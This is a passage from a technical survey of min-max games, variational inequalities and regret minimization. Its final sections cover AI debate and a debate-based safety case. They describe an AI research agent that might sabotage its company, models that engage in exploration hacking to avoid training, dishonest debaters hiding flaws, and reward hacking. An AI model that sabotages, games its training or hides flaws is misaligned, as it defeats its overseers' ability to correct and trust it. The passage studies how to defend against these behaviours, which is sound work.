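The game in which Hsieh and colleagues found an attracting cycle satisfies the weak condition but not the Minty condition. Its payoff is xy + c(y²/2 − y⁴/4). With z* = (0, 0), F(z) · z equals −c(y² − y⁴), which is negative when y is between 0 and 1, so the Minty condition fails. But |F(z)|² is at least y², so the weak condition holds with ρ = 2c, or 0.02 if c = 0.01. Players who start on the cycle and use Diakonikolas and colleagues' long steps therefore leave it and converge to the origin. This doesn't contradict Hsieh and colleagues' result, which requires the steps to shrink.

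The origin is still a bad point for the maximizer, so a weak Minty point, unlike a Minty point, need not be an equilibrium in any useful sense.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an example from reinforcement learning, von Neumann's ratio game, whose objective is one bilinear function divided by another. For some payoffs, the Minty condition fails but the weak Minty condition holds. The convergence proof covers only unconstrained players, though, and the players in this game have constraints.

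#### High accuracy with ellipsoids

Extragradient becomes slow when ε is tiny, since 100 times the accuracy takes 10,000 times as many steps. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*, gave the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of variables d and in log(1/ε). It searches a convex set by keeping an ellipsoid that contains every Minty point:

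1. Test whether the center of the ellipsoid is an approximate stationary point. If so, stop.
2. Otherwise, take a gradient step from the center a to a new point b, and compute F(b).
3. Every Minty point z* satisfies F(b) · (a − z*) ≥ γ, where γ is a small positive number of order ε². Discard the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of a.
4. Enclose the remaining half in a new ellipsoid and repeat.

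If the center falls outside the feasible set, the algorithm instead cuts along a plane that separates the center from the set.

The gradient step in the second line plays the same role as the trial step in extragradient. Using F(a) would also give a valid cut, but a Minty point could lie on the cutting plane. The ellipsoid could then keep getting thinner around that point without its center ever being a solution. The margin γ keeps every Minty point away from the cuts, which limits how thin the ellipsoid can become. Since the ellipsoid's volume shrinks by a constant factor about every 5d rounds, the algorithm must find a solution before reaching that limit.

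With 100 variables between −1 and 1, and with both L and the largest length of F equal to 1, the bound is about 1.5 million rounds for ε = 0.01 and about 3.3 million for ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Between those two values of ε, 1/ε² grows by a factor of 10¹⁶. The algorithm finds only stationary points. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a Minty point itself can take on the order of 2ᵈ evaluations of F, even when one exists and the required accuracy is constant.

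#### When the condition fails

Deciding whether a variational inequality satisfies the Minty condition is coNP-complete, so no efficient general test exists unless P = NP. The exception is a game given as a full table of payoffs, where linear programming can settle the question. In other cases, a user can run the algorithm without testing first, because Anagnostides and colleagues showed that it can always return either an approximate stationary point or a proof that the Minty condition fails.

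The proof that no Minty point exists is a probability distribution over points. In the (x − y)² game, F(z) is (−2, −2) at the point (0, 1) and (2, 2) at (0, −1). If a Minty point z* existed, the average of F(z) · (z − z*) over these two points would be at least zero. But the terms with z* cancel because the two values of F sum to zero, and F(z) · z is −2 at both points, so the average is −2.

Finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard in general variational inequalities, and finding a proof of failure is NP-hard, but an algorithm can find one or the other in polynomial time. It may return only the proof of failure, so hard games remain hard. The algorithm is also impractical for games between large neural networks, because storing its ellipsoid takes about d² numbers for d parameters.

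### Hidden convex games

In some nonconvex games, the players' parameters affect the payoff only through a few quantities, and the payoff is convex-concave in those. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, call these hidden convex-concave games. The minimizer picks parameters θ, the maximizer picks φ, and the payoff is H(u(θ), v(φ)), where H is convex in u and concave in v. For example, in matching pennies each player could choose any real number and convert it to a probability of heads with an S-shaped function. The payoff is bilinear in the probabilities but nonconvex in the numbers.

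Suppose (u*, v*) is an equilibrium of H and some parameters θ* and φ* produce it. If the minimizer switches to any other θ, the payoff becomes H(u(θ), v*), which is at least H(u*, v*) because u* is a best reply among all possible outputs. Similarly, the maximizer cannot raise the payoff by changing φ. So (θ*, φ*) is a global equilibrium, however complicated the maps u and v are.

The maps can still prevent gradient methods from reaching the hidden equilibrium. Let u(θ) = θ + 2 sin θ, and suppose the equilibrium is at u = 0. A minimizer who starts at θ = 1 can decrease u steadily to 0, but one who starts at θ = 5 gets stuck at θ ≈ 4.19, where u has a local minimum of about 2.46. Flokas and colleagues call a starting point safe if each output can reach its equilibrium value without passing a point where its gradient is zero.

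They proved that, with infinitely small steps, gradient descent-ascent converges from safe starting points to the hidden equilibrium if H is strictly convex in u or strictly concave in v. Their proof assumes that a separate set of parameters controls each output. Without strictness, the players can cycle, as they do in matching pennies and the game xy. Adding a small convex penalty to H stops the cycling but moves the equilibrium slightly.

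*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) lists policy optimization and optimal control among the uses of hidden convexity. In reinforcement learning, for example, suppose a player earns 1 only by going right at two successive steps, which it does with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The expected reward p₁p₂ is not concave in these probabilities, but it is linear in how often the player goes right both times. At p₁ = p₂ = 0, changing either probability alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a learner that starts there and follows the gradient never moves.

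*Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (2026) studies the same structure in online learning, where the losses change from round to round.

#### From hidden convexity to gradient dominance

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs u with respect to the parameters θ. By the chain rule, the minimizer's gradient is Jᵀ∇ᵤH. If σ is the smallest singular value of J, meaning that Jᵀ shrinks no vector by more than a factor of σ, and H is strongly convex in u with constant μ, then

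|Jᵀ∇ᵤH|² ≥ σ²|∇ᵤH|² ≥ 2μσ²(H − min H).

This is the PŁ condition with constant μσ². If the same holds for the maximizer, Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that alternating gradient descent-ascent converges to a global equilibrium. Their rate bound contains the product of three such constants, and therefore σ⁶. If σ falls by a factor of 10 for both players, the bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of a million. If σ reaches zero, as at the local minimum of u above, the guarantee no longer applies.

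#### Very wide neural networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved that σ stays safely above zero in some games between neural networks. Each player trains a network with one hidden layer. The payoff consists of a strongly convex loss on each network's outputs and a bilinear term that connects the two players, and the proof assumes that an equilibrium exists. The argument has three steps:

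1. With suitable random initial weights, σ is large with high probability if the hidden layers are wide enough.
2. Because the networks are smooth, σ stays large for all weights within a certain distance of the initial ones.
3. Under the PŁ condition the steps shrink geometrically, so their total length is bounded. In a wide enough network, this total is less than the distance in the second step, and training never leaves the safe region.

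The players then reach an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only as log(1/ε). A simple gradient method thus has a global guarantee in a nonconvex-nonconcave game.

The required width is of order n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on μ, 1,000 examples with 100 inputs need about 10 million hidden units. A dataset of 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, which is small by current standards, needs about 3 × 10¹¹. The proof for minimizing a single loss requires a width of only order n. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis require more because their payoffs are more general and harder to control along the path.

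Players can also choose the inputs to fixed random networks, as an attacker does when looking for an image that a classifier will mislabel. With a small convex penalty on the outputs, alternating gradient descent-ascent again finds an approximate equilibrium with high probability, in about 1/ε steps up to a logarithmic factor. This result depends on the weights being random, because for some choices of weights the method gets stuck at a bad point.

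Generative adversarial networks also have some hidden structure, since their standard payoff is linear in the probability distribution of the generated images and concave in the discriminator's outputs. But σ is positive only if small changes in the generator's parameters can shift probability between images in every possible way, which is impossible with a finite number of parameters. The mean-field methods described earlier instead work directly with the distribution.

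In principle, one can check hidden convexity in two parts. The form of H is often visible from the formula, and a computer can calculate σ for given parameters. But σ has to stay positive throughout training, and Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider it impractical to compute at every step. Their theorem guarantees in advance that σ will stay positive only for very wide networks with one hidden layer, whereas practical networks usually have many layers of fixed width. They note that σ can come close to zero when such networks are trained, and the bounds may then give no useful limit on training time.

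## Weaker equilibria that remain computable

One can also weaken the equilibrium instead of restricting the payoff. The players can draw their actions jointly rather than independently, and the equilibrium can protect them against fewer deviations. Neither change is enough by itself. Finding a local min-max equilibrium is PPAD-hard even though it protects only against small deviations, and joint randomization alone does not make zero-sum games any easier. Combining the two changes gives solutions that gradient descent can find.

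### Why joint randomization is not enough

As in Markov games, the players can aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. A traffic light, for example, can show green to one driver and red to the other, which independent coin tosses can't do reliably. In general-sum games with a small payoff table, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, but no-regret play quickly reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

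In a two-player zero-sum game, joint randomization gains nothing. Suppose the players draw (x, y) from an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, and let v be the expected payoff. Neither player can gain more than ε by switching to a fixed action, so for every x′ and y′

E[f(x′, y)] ≥ v − ε and E[f(x, y′)] ≤ v + ε,

where E denotes the expected value. Let p be the distribution of x alone and q the distribution of y alone, known as the marginals. Since x′ is fixed, the first expected value depends only on q, so we can write it as f(x′, q). Similarly, the second is f(p, y′).

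Now let the players draw independently from p and q. Averaging the first inequality over x′ and the second over y′ shows that f(p, q) lies between v − ε and v + ε. Therefore

f(x′, q) ≥ f(p, q) − 2ε and f(p, y′) ≤ f(p, q) + 2ε,

so p and q form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

Any fast algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria would therefore also find Nash equilibria of large zero-sum games quickly, which the √N lower bound rules out for players who have only a best-response oracle. Exact coarse correlated equilibria can also be as complicated as Nash equilibria. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, describe a smooth game by Samuel Karlin whose only mixed equilibrium has each player randomize over infinitely many points. Every coarse correlated equilibrium of that game does the same.

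### Regret against a chosen family of deviations

A deviation is a map φ that replaces each action x with another action φ(x). Given a family Φ of deviations, a player's Φ-regret is the most that any single φ in the family would have saved over T rounds:

Φ-regret = max over φ in Φ of the sum over t of [ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(φ(xₜ))],

where ℓₜ is the loss in round t. If Φ contains only constant maps, which send every action to the same one, this is external regret. If Φ contains every map, it is swap regret.

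Amy Greenwald and Amir Jafari connected this to equilibria in 2003. If each player's average Φ-regret over T rounds is at most ε, then the pair of actions from a round picked at random is a draw from an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium, a joint distribution from which no player can gain more than ε by applying a deviation in Φ. This holds because a deviation's average gain over the rounds equals its expected gain in a random round. A smaller Φ makes the problem easier, but the guarantee then covers fewer deviations.

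### Finitely many deviations

Cai and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for any finite family, even if the payoffs are nonconvex and the deviations make long jumps. In each round, the player does the following:

1. Run multiplicative weights with the deviations as its actions. This gives a probability for each deviation.
2. Start at any point and apply √T deviations in a row, drawing each one at random with these probabilities.
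3. Play a random point from the resulting chain.
4. Score each deviation by the payoff it would have earned from the point played.

Multiplicative weights ensures that no single deviation would have done much better than a random one. A random deviation would not have helped much either, because applying one more random deviation to a random point of the chain moves the player one place along it. The intermediate payoffs cancel, leaving only those at the two ends of the chain, so the expected gain is at most 1/√T.

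If two players have 1,000 deviations each, about 78,000 rounds are enough to reach ε = 0.1 with probability 99%, regardless of the dimension. But this guarantee covers only those 1,000 deviations. To cover every deviation that changes at a bounded rate, Cai and colleagues use a fine grid of deviations, and the average regret falls only as T^(−1/(d+2)). In 100 dimensions, halving the regret takes about 5 × 10³⁰ times as many rounds.

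### Small deviations

An infinite family can be manageable if every deviation moves the player by at most a small distance δ. Cai and colleagues study three such families:

- **Shifts** move every point by the same vector v, then to the nearest feasible point if necessary.
- **Interpolations** move every point the same fraction of the way toward a fixed point x′. The fraction is at most δ/D, where D is the diameter of the feasible set.
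- **Mixtures** are weighted averages of finitely many given maps, each of which moves a point by at most δ.

Ordinary gradient descent handles shifts and interpolations. To see why for shifts, suppose the player never reaches the edge of the feasible set. The step size is η and the gradient of the loss in round t is gₜ. To first order, shifting every point by −v would have saved v · gₜ in round t. But the gradients also determine where the player ends up, since the steps ηgₜ add up to x₁ − x_{T+1}. The total saving is therefore

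v · (x₁ − x_{T+1})/η ≤ δD/η,

which does not grow with the number of rounds.

This holds even if the players never converge. On the attracting cycle that Hsieh and colleagues found, the gradients are never close to zero, but their average over many trips around the cycle is nearly zero. The solution is the whole list of points on the cycle, not their average or the last one. Daskalakis had proposed a similar target in 2023, a distribution under which each player's expected gradient is nearly zero.

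At the edge of the feasible set the proof takes more care, and the bounds grow as √T. With G and L again the payoff's Lipschitz and smoothness constants, and with a suitable step size, the average regret is at most

2G√(δ(δ + D)/T) + Lδ²/2 for shifts, and 2δG/√T + Lδ²/2 for interpolations.

The term Lδ²/2 bounds the error of the first-order estimate, and more rounds do not reduce it. A move of length δ can gain at most Gδ, however badly the player plays, so the guarantee is meaningful only if δ is below 2G/L. The table shows the bound for interpolations after 10,000 rounds, with G = L = 1.

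| Longest move δ | Most that any move could gain | Guaranteed limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00025 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2 | No better than 2 |

If both players use the optimistic gradient method, which predicts the next gradient from the last one, the number of rounds needed for shifts falls from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε^(4/3). Here ε is the error excluding the Lδ²/2 term.

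Local min-max equilibria are PPAD-hard to find in this same range, with ε above Lδ²/2. The difference in difficulty comes from allowing a distribution over pairs of points. If all the probability is on one pair, protection against every shift is the same as a local min-max equilibrium. When the probability is spread over many pairs, a single shift breaks the equilibrium only if it helps enough on average across all of them.

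#### Why greater accuracy is hard

Cai and colleagues also proved that getting ε far below δ² is NP-hard if Φ contains all moves of length at most δ, or even just the interpolations and one extra deviation. The proof needs only one player and uses the problem of finding a large group of mutual friends. Let A be a table with a 1 for each pair of friends and a 0 for every other pair, and let the player maximize

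x · Ax − (1 − 1/k)(x₁ + … + x_d)²,

where each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. By a theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus, this payoff rises in some direction from the origin if the largest group of mutual friends has more than k members, and falls in every direction if it has fewer. The gradient at the origin is zero either way. Only a solution accurate enough to detect the curvature can tell the two cases apart.

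#### Which small deviations gradient descent can handle

Gradient descent can fail even against simple local deviations. One such deviation moves the player in a fixed direction and stops at the boundary, whereas a shift would slide along it. Cai and colleagues show that an adversary can drive gradient descent around a triangle so that the player would gain from this deviation on every lap. The average regret therefore stays proportional to δ.

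*Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (2026) studies a general class of deviations that gradient descent can handle, and the equilibria they give in convex games. For these deviations, the displacement x − φ(x) is the gradient of a potential function h. A gradient step lowers h by about η times the deviation's saving in that round, so the total saving is roughly the overall fall in h divided by η. The potential is linear for a shift and proportional to the squared distance from x′ for an interpolation. A deviation that saves on every lap of a loop can't have a potential, because h would return to its starting value after each lap.

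### What a locally protected player can lose

Suppose a player's loss is |x| on the interval [−1, 1], and the player alternates between x = ½ and x = −½. The average loss is ½, and staying at 0 would have given zero loss, so the average external regret is ½. But applying the same shift of up to ½ in every round lowers the loss in one round by as much as it raises it in the next, so the player has no regret against such shifts.

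In Cai and colleagues' example, the loss is convex, and a short interpolation toward 0 would reveal the problem. Gradient descent wouldn't keep playing this way, because it also has low external regret on convex losses. It doesn't have this guarantee when losses are nonconvex.

### Inequalities that hold on average

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, replace the single point that solves a variational inequality for F with a distribution of points z that satisfies

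E[F(z) · (φ(z) − z)] ≥ −ε for every φ in Φ.

In the simplest version, Φ contains only constant maps, and online gradient descent solves the problem. At each step, the method treats F(zₜ) as the gradient of a linear loss. The regret bound for linear losses holds for any sequence of vectors of length at most B, however they are chosen, so the average of F(zₜ) · (zₜ − z′) is at most DB/√T for every z′. This is the required inequality for a point drawn uniformly at random from z₁, …, z_T. With D = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the method needs 10,000 steps in any dimension.

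Finding a single point that satisfies an inequality involving F at that same point is a fixed-point problem, and it is PPAD-hard even when F is linear. The version in which the inequality only has to hold on average doesn't require F to be continuous, and it remains tractable under coupled constraints.

The distribution that picks (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability, which ruled out a Minty point in the (x − y)² game, satisfies the expected inequality strictly. It is also the game's mixed equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that a distribution satisfying the inequality strictly exists exactly when the Minty condition fails. However, the single pair (0, 0) also satisfies the expected inequality, and it gives the maximizer the worst possible payoff.

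#### Linear and quadratic deviations

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm for the family of all linear maps from the feasible set to itself. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension and in log(1/ε). It uses a method called "ellipsoid against hope", which Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden introduced in 2008:

1. Search for a linear map φ that gains at least ε at every point z, according to the estimate −F(z) · (φ(z) − z).
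2. No such map exists, because every linear map in the family leaves some point in place, and its gain there is zero.
3. Run the ellipsoid method on this hopeless search anyway. Whenever it proposes a map, respond with a point that the map leaves in place, which is easy to compute for linear maps.
4. After polynomially many proposals, no linear map gains ε at all the collected points. By the minimax theorem, one can weight these points so that no linear map gains more than ε on average.

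The method fails for quadratic maps because finding a fixed point of such a map is PPAD-hard. Even a single quadratic map φ makes the expected inequality hard to solve. If F(z) = z − φ(z), the condition becomes E|φ(z) − z|² ≤ ε, so any solution must include an approximate fixed point of φ.

Cai and colleagues' algorithm for finite families can handle a quadratic deviation because it compares actual payoffs, which, unlike first-order estimates of long moves, cancel along a chain of deviations.

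#### What payoff a solution guarantees

For some functions, solving the expected inequality also guarantees a share of the best possible payoff. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples includes the payoff u(x) = 1 + 8x³ − 6x⁴, which has a maximum of 3 at x = 1 and is flat at x = 0, where u = 1. For every x,

u′(x)(1 − x) ≥ 3 − 3u(x).

In a solution, the left side averages at most zero, since otherwise moving toward 1 would appear to help. The average payoff is therefore at least 1, which is a third of the maximum and exactly what a player stuck at x = 0 gets.

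### Low regret over a recent window

Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, weaken regret in a different way and keep a single point for each player. Their local regret is the sum over all rounds of

|∇Fₜ(xₜ)|²,

where Fₜ is the average of the last w losses. If the feasible set has an edge, they use a version of the gradient that ignores any part pointing out of the set.

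The averaging is necessary. Suppose the window length w is 1 and an adversary tosses a fair coin to choose between the losses x and −x on [−1, 1]. The learner has to pick a point before seeing the result, so the gradient has length 1 at least half the time, whatever it picks. With a longer window, the newest loss has less influence on the average.

After each round, their algorithm runs gradient descent on the average of the last w losses until the gradient of that average is at most G/w. The next round replaces one old loss in the average with a new one, which changes the gradient by at most 2G/w. The gradient at the point played is therefore at most 3G/w, or 0.01 if G = 1 and w = 300. If the losses also lie between −1 and 1 and have smoothness constant 1, the algorithm averages about 1,200 descent steps per round over a long game, regardless of the number of variables. Each step requires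 300 gradients.

If every player uses this algorithm, each player's point is nearly stationary against the average of the opponents' last w choices. Hazan and colleagues call this a smoothed local equilibrium. They relate it to a known method that stabilizes generative adversarial networks by keeping a buffer of past discriminators and training the generator against all of them.

The players' current points need not be stable against each other, though. If the players nearly stood still for a whole window, their points would form an ordinary first-order stationary point. So unless PPAD equals P, the players must keep moving for a very long time in some games. Cai and colleagues also object that letting each player experience the average of past losses takes a lot of coordination.

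*Regret minimization in stochastic non-convex learning via a proximal-gradient approach* (2020) extends local regret to constrained problems with noisy gradients. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) considers opponents who react to a player's earlier choices. The loss then depends on products of strategies from consecutive rounds and is nonconvex, so the paper proposes a local version of regret based on a convex approximation around the strategies played.

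### Swap regret with many actions

Swap regret allows more deviations than external regret because, in hindsight, the player may choose a replacement for each action and substitute it wherever that action was played. If all players have low average swap regret, their play forms an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing actions, even after seeing which action the joint draw assigned to them. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to deviate before seeing that action.

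Older algorithms needed on the order of N log N/ε² rounds to reduce average swap regret to ε, compared with log N/ε² for external regret. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) and *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) independently cut the number of rounds for swap regret to roughly (log N/ε²)^(1/ε).

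Dagan and colleagues' method, TreeSwap, turns any algorithm for external regret into one for swap regret. Suppose the original algorithm has average regret of at most ε after M rounds. TreeSwap runs copies of it at several speeds. With three levels and M = 100, a game lasts a million rounds:

- The slow copy runs for the whole game and updates its strategy every 10,000 rounds.
- The middle copy restarts every 10,000 rounds and updates every 100.
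- The fast copy restarts every 100 rounds and updates every round.

In each round, the player chooses one of the three current strategies at random.

To bound the swap regret, let S₀ be the average payoff of the best fixed action for the whole game. Let S₁ be the average payoff if one could choose the best action separately for each block of 10,000 rounds, S₂ the same for blocks of 100, and S₃ for single rounds. The slow copy has low external regret, so it earns at least S₀ − ε. Its strategy stays constant within each block of 10,000 rounds, so no swap could raise its payoff above S₁, and swapping gains at most S₁ − S₀ + ε. Similarly, the gains for the other copies are at most S₂ − S₁ + ε and S₃ − S₂ + ε. The average of the three is

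(S₃ − S₀)/3 + ε ≤ ⅓ + ε.

With d levels, TreeSwap has swap regret of at most 1/d + ε after Mᵈ rounds. High accuracy therefore requires many levels, and each extra level multiplies the length of the game by M. The table compares the number of rounds each method needs for 2¹⁰⁰ actions. It uses the best number of levels for TreeSwap and omits constants for the older methods.

| Average regret | External regret | Swap regret, older methods | Swap regret, TreeSwap |
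|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 139 | 4 × 10³² | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.2 | 867 | 2 × 10³³ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.1 | 3,466 | 9 × 10³³ | 10⁶¹ |

TreeSwap is much faster at low accuracy, but the older methods need fewer rounds when ε is 0.1. Some exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable, because Dagan and colleagues proved that every algorithm needs at least 2^(c/ε^(1/3)) rounds for some constant c > 0, or about N/ε² rounds if that is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors.

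These bounds also assume that swap regret is measured on the player's probabilities. If it is measured on the actions drawn, about N/ε² rounds are needed at any accuracy.

TreeSwap needs about as much computation per round as the algorithm it starts from. With counterfactual regret minimization, it finds ε-approximate correlated equilibria of games like poker in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, for any fixed ε. Peng and Rubinstein obtained the same result and note that researchers had often conjectured the problem was intractable. TreeSwap also works with infinitely many actions if the Littlestone dimension is finite. Before this result, researchers did not know whether such games always have approximate correlated equilibria.

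Researchers are now looking for families of deviations between constant maps and arbitrary swaps. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (2025) proposes one that remains tractable in convex games. Efficient algorithms also exist for all linear deviations in these games. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) lists as an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for richer families that a polynomial number of parameters can describe, such as low-degree polynomials.

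## Self-play and debate between AI systems

In self-play, a model learns a game by competing against copies of itself or against another model that is learning at the same time. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a form of self-play for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so the game is zero-sum. The hope is that false claims are easier to attack than to defend, which would make honesty the best strategy. The limits on computing equilibria matter here because training still has to find that strategy.

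### Debating with the help of an oracle

In *AI safety by debate via regret minimization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) treat debate as a repeated game in which each possible statement is an action. They estimate that a debater with a vocabulary of 200,000 words and a limit of 100 words per statement has about 2¹⁷⁰⁰ statements to choose from. Many are nonsense or mean the same thing, but any realistic count is still far too large for multiplicative weights, which must update a weight for every action.

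Chen and colleagues model a powerful AI as an oracle that finds the best statement against everything the opponent has said so far. By Hazan and Koren's √N theorem, a debater with only these exact best responses may need about 10²⁵⁶ steps to reach low regret. But if the oracle can also add random noise to the payoffs before it optimizes, following the perturbed leader gives low external regret in time polynomial in the length of a statement.

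The main result concerns internal regret, which is the most a player could have gained by replacing one statement with another every time they used it. In each round, the algorithm calls the perturbed oracle many times to find promising replacements. It then computes a mixture of statements that those replacements, taken together, would leave unchanged. With 2¹⁷⁰⁰ statements, the bounds in the proof give an average internal regret of 0.1 after about 2 million debates, with about 40 million oracle calls before each debate. If both players use the algorithm, their play forms an approximate correlated equilibrium.

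This guarantee is weak because a debater can talk gibberish and still have almost no internal regret. A debater who picks all 100 words at random uses any given statement with probability of about 2⁻¹⁷⁰⁰, so replacing that one statement would gain almost nothing. Swap regret, which allows a player to replace every statement at once, can be up to 2¹⁷⁰⁰ times as large. The algorithm's rules even allow it to give no weight to the statements the oracle found and spread its probability evenly over all the others. External regret is a more useful target, since a debater who talks gibberish would do badly compared with the best single statement.

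### Noise on every statement

Both results assume an oracle that can handle an enormous amount of noise. Chen and colleagues use one random number for each statement the opponent could make for external regret, and one for each pair of statements, or about 2³⁴⁰⁰, for internal regret.

No computer could store these numbers, but a short program could generate any one of them on demand. The oracle would still have to find the best option after adding the noise. If many replacements were about equally good, it would have to search for the one with the most favorable random number, which skill at arguing would not help it find. As in the game of naming the higher corner, perturbed best responses can be much harder to compute than ordinary ones.

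A real debater might not need to add noise explicitly, because language models already sample their words at random. Low regret requires only that the probabilities follow past payoffs closely enough. But no theorem shows that training produces such probabilities, so assuming that an AI can act as a perturbed oracle means assuming that it can solve the hardest part of the problem.

### A safety case that depends on equilibrium

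A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They argue that debate training could make the agent honest enough that its remaining errors would do little harm.

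Their first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better with any other policy. They divide this into three subclaims:

1. An efficient pair of models at such an equilibrium exists. The evidence would be a mathematical proof for the debate rules in use.
2. Training has reached a local equilibrium. The evidence would be that further training brings little improvement and that the models' outputs look reasonable.
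3. This local equilibrium is also an approximate global equilibrium. The evidence would have to show that training can find a global equilibrium in a realistic time and that the models have not avoided better strategies.

As evidence for the third subclaim, Buhl and colleagues point out that tabular Stackelberg games are easy to solve, though they call this evidence weak and note that debate is not a tabular game. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other gives its best reply. If a table lists all the payoffs, a computer can find the best reply to each of the first player's strategies and compare the results in time proportional to the table's size. But a table for two debaters, each with 2¹⁷⁰⁰ possible statements, would have 2³⁴⁰⁰ entries.

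They also admit to having no good evidence that gradient descent would avoid getting stuck at a poor local solution. Their main worry is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They think this is the most important way for training to fail, but call that view "mostly a hunch", and they do not yet know how to rule out exploration hacking.

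There are also reasons to doubt the second subclaim. Finding even a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard in the worst case, and steady rewards do not show that training has found one, since the players may be cycling. Even if training reaches a local equilibrium, that equilibrium may be a bad one, as in the (x − y)² game.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists some of these gaps as research problems: whether theory can detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy.

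### Flaws that neither debater can find

The first subclaim requires debate rules under which an honest player can win without vastly more computing power than its opponent. In many versions of debate, one player splits a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to attack. A dishonest player can exploit this by hiding a flaw that neither player can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly verify that the number is not prime, so they know that one of these claims is false. But finding out which one would require factoring the number, which no known method can do efficiently.

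In prover-estimator debate, the prover divides up the claim as before, but the estimator only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks one part and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The next round examines that part in the same way, and a human judge settles the last round. In the example, the estimator can say that each range has a 10% chance of containing the smallest factor, and the prover cannot profit from this without knowing where the factor is.

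The method works only for arguments that do not depend too heavily on any one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of the positive studies would leave the evidence evenly split, so ρ is 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

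Suppose that the prover can answer all the subclaims correctly and that the argument is stable, both with high enough probability. In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where the prover commits first, the prover's answer is then correct with probability above 1 − 5ε. The estimator can be a circuit that consults the prover, with a size of order

q · 2³𐞥 · n · d²/η², where η = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹.

Here q is the number of parts at each step, d is the number of levels and n is the length of the question. With q = ρ = 2, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10¹¹ times n, ignoring constants. An argument this small has only 32 final parts, and checking them all would take much less computation. The method can save work in much larger arguments if ρ is small compared with q.

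#### An estimator that exists but may be hard to find

To prove that a good estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use online gradient descent:

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test, based on the prover's strategy, that can tell the estimator's probabilities from the true answers with an advantage of at least δ.
3. If there is one, adjust the probabilities to reduce that advantage, and repeat.

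The true answers would pass every test, so the estimator's regret compared with them grows by at least δ at each step. The regret bound for gradient descent therefore limits the number of steps to order 2𐞥/δ². With q = 3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 800 steps, ignoring constants. The final estimator only has to repeat these adjustments, so it can be small.

However, each adjustment depends on the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run the procedure. As with Lipton and Young's short lists of actions, a good strategy has a short description, but the proof gives no efficient way to find it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as an open problem whether the exponential-time step is necessary. AISI thinks it probably is, and asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version would work.

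Training could still succeed, because a network could learn to estimate probabilities from the rewards without ever seeing the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using any standard method that converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium, but no known method converges efficiently for all neural networks. They also suggest checking whether the prover's payoff is above a known threshold. That test is reliable only if the estimator is close to its best reply, since a dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff against a poorly trained estimator.

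### Debate training in practice

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported on debate training with a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One copy solved a math problem, another criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. For comparison, they also trained a solver with the same judge but no critic.

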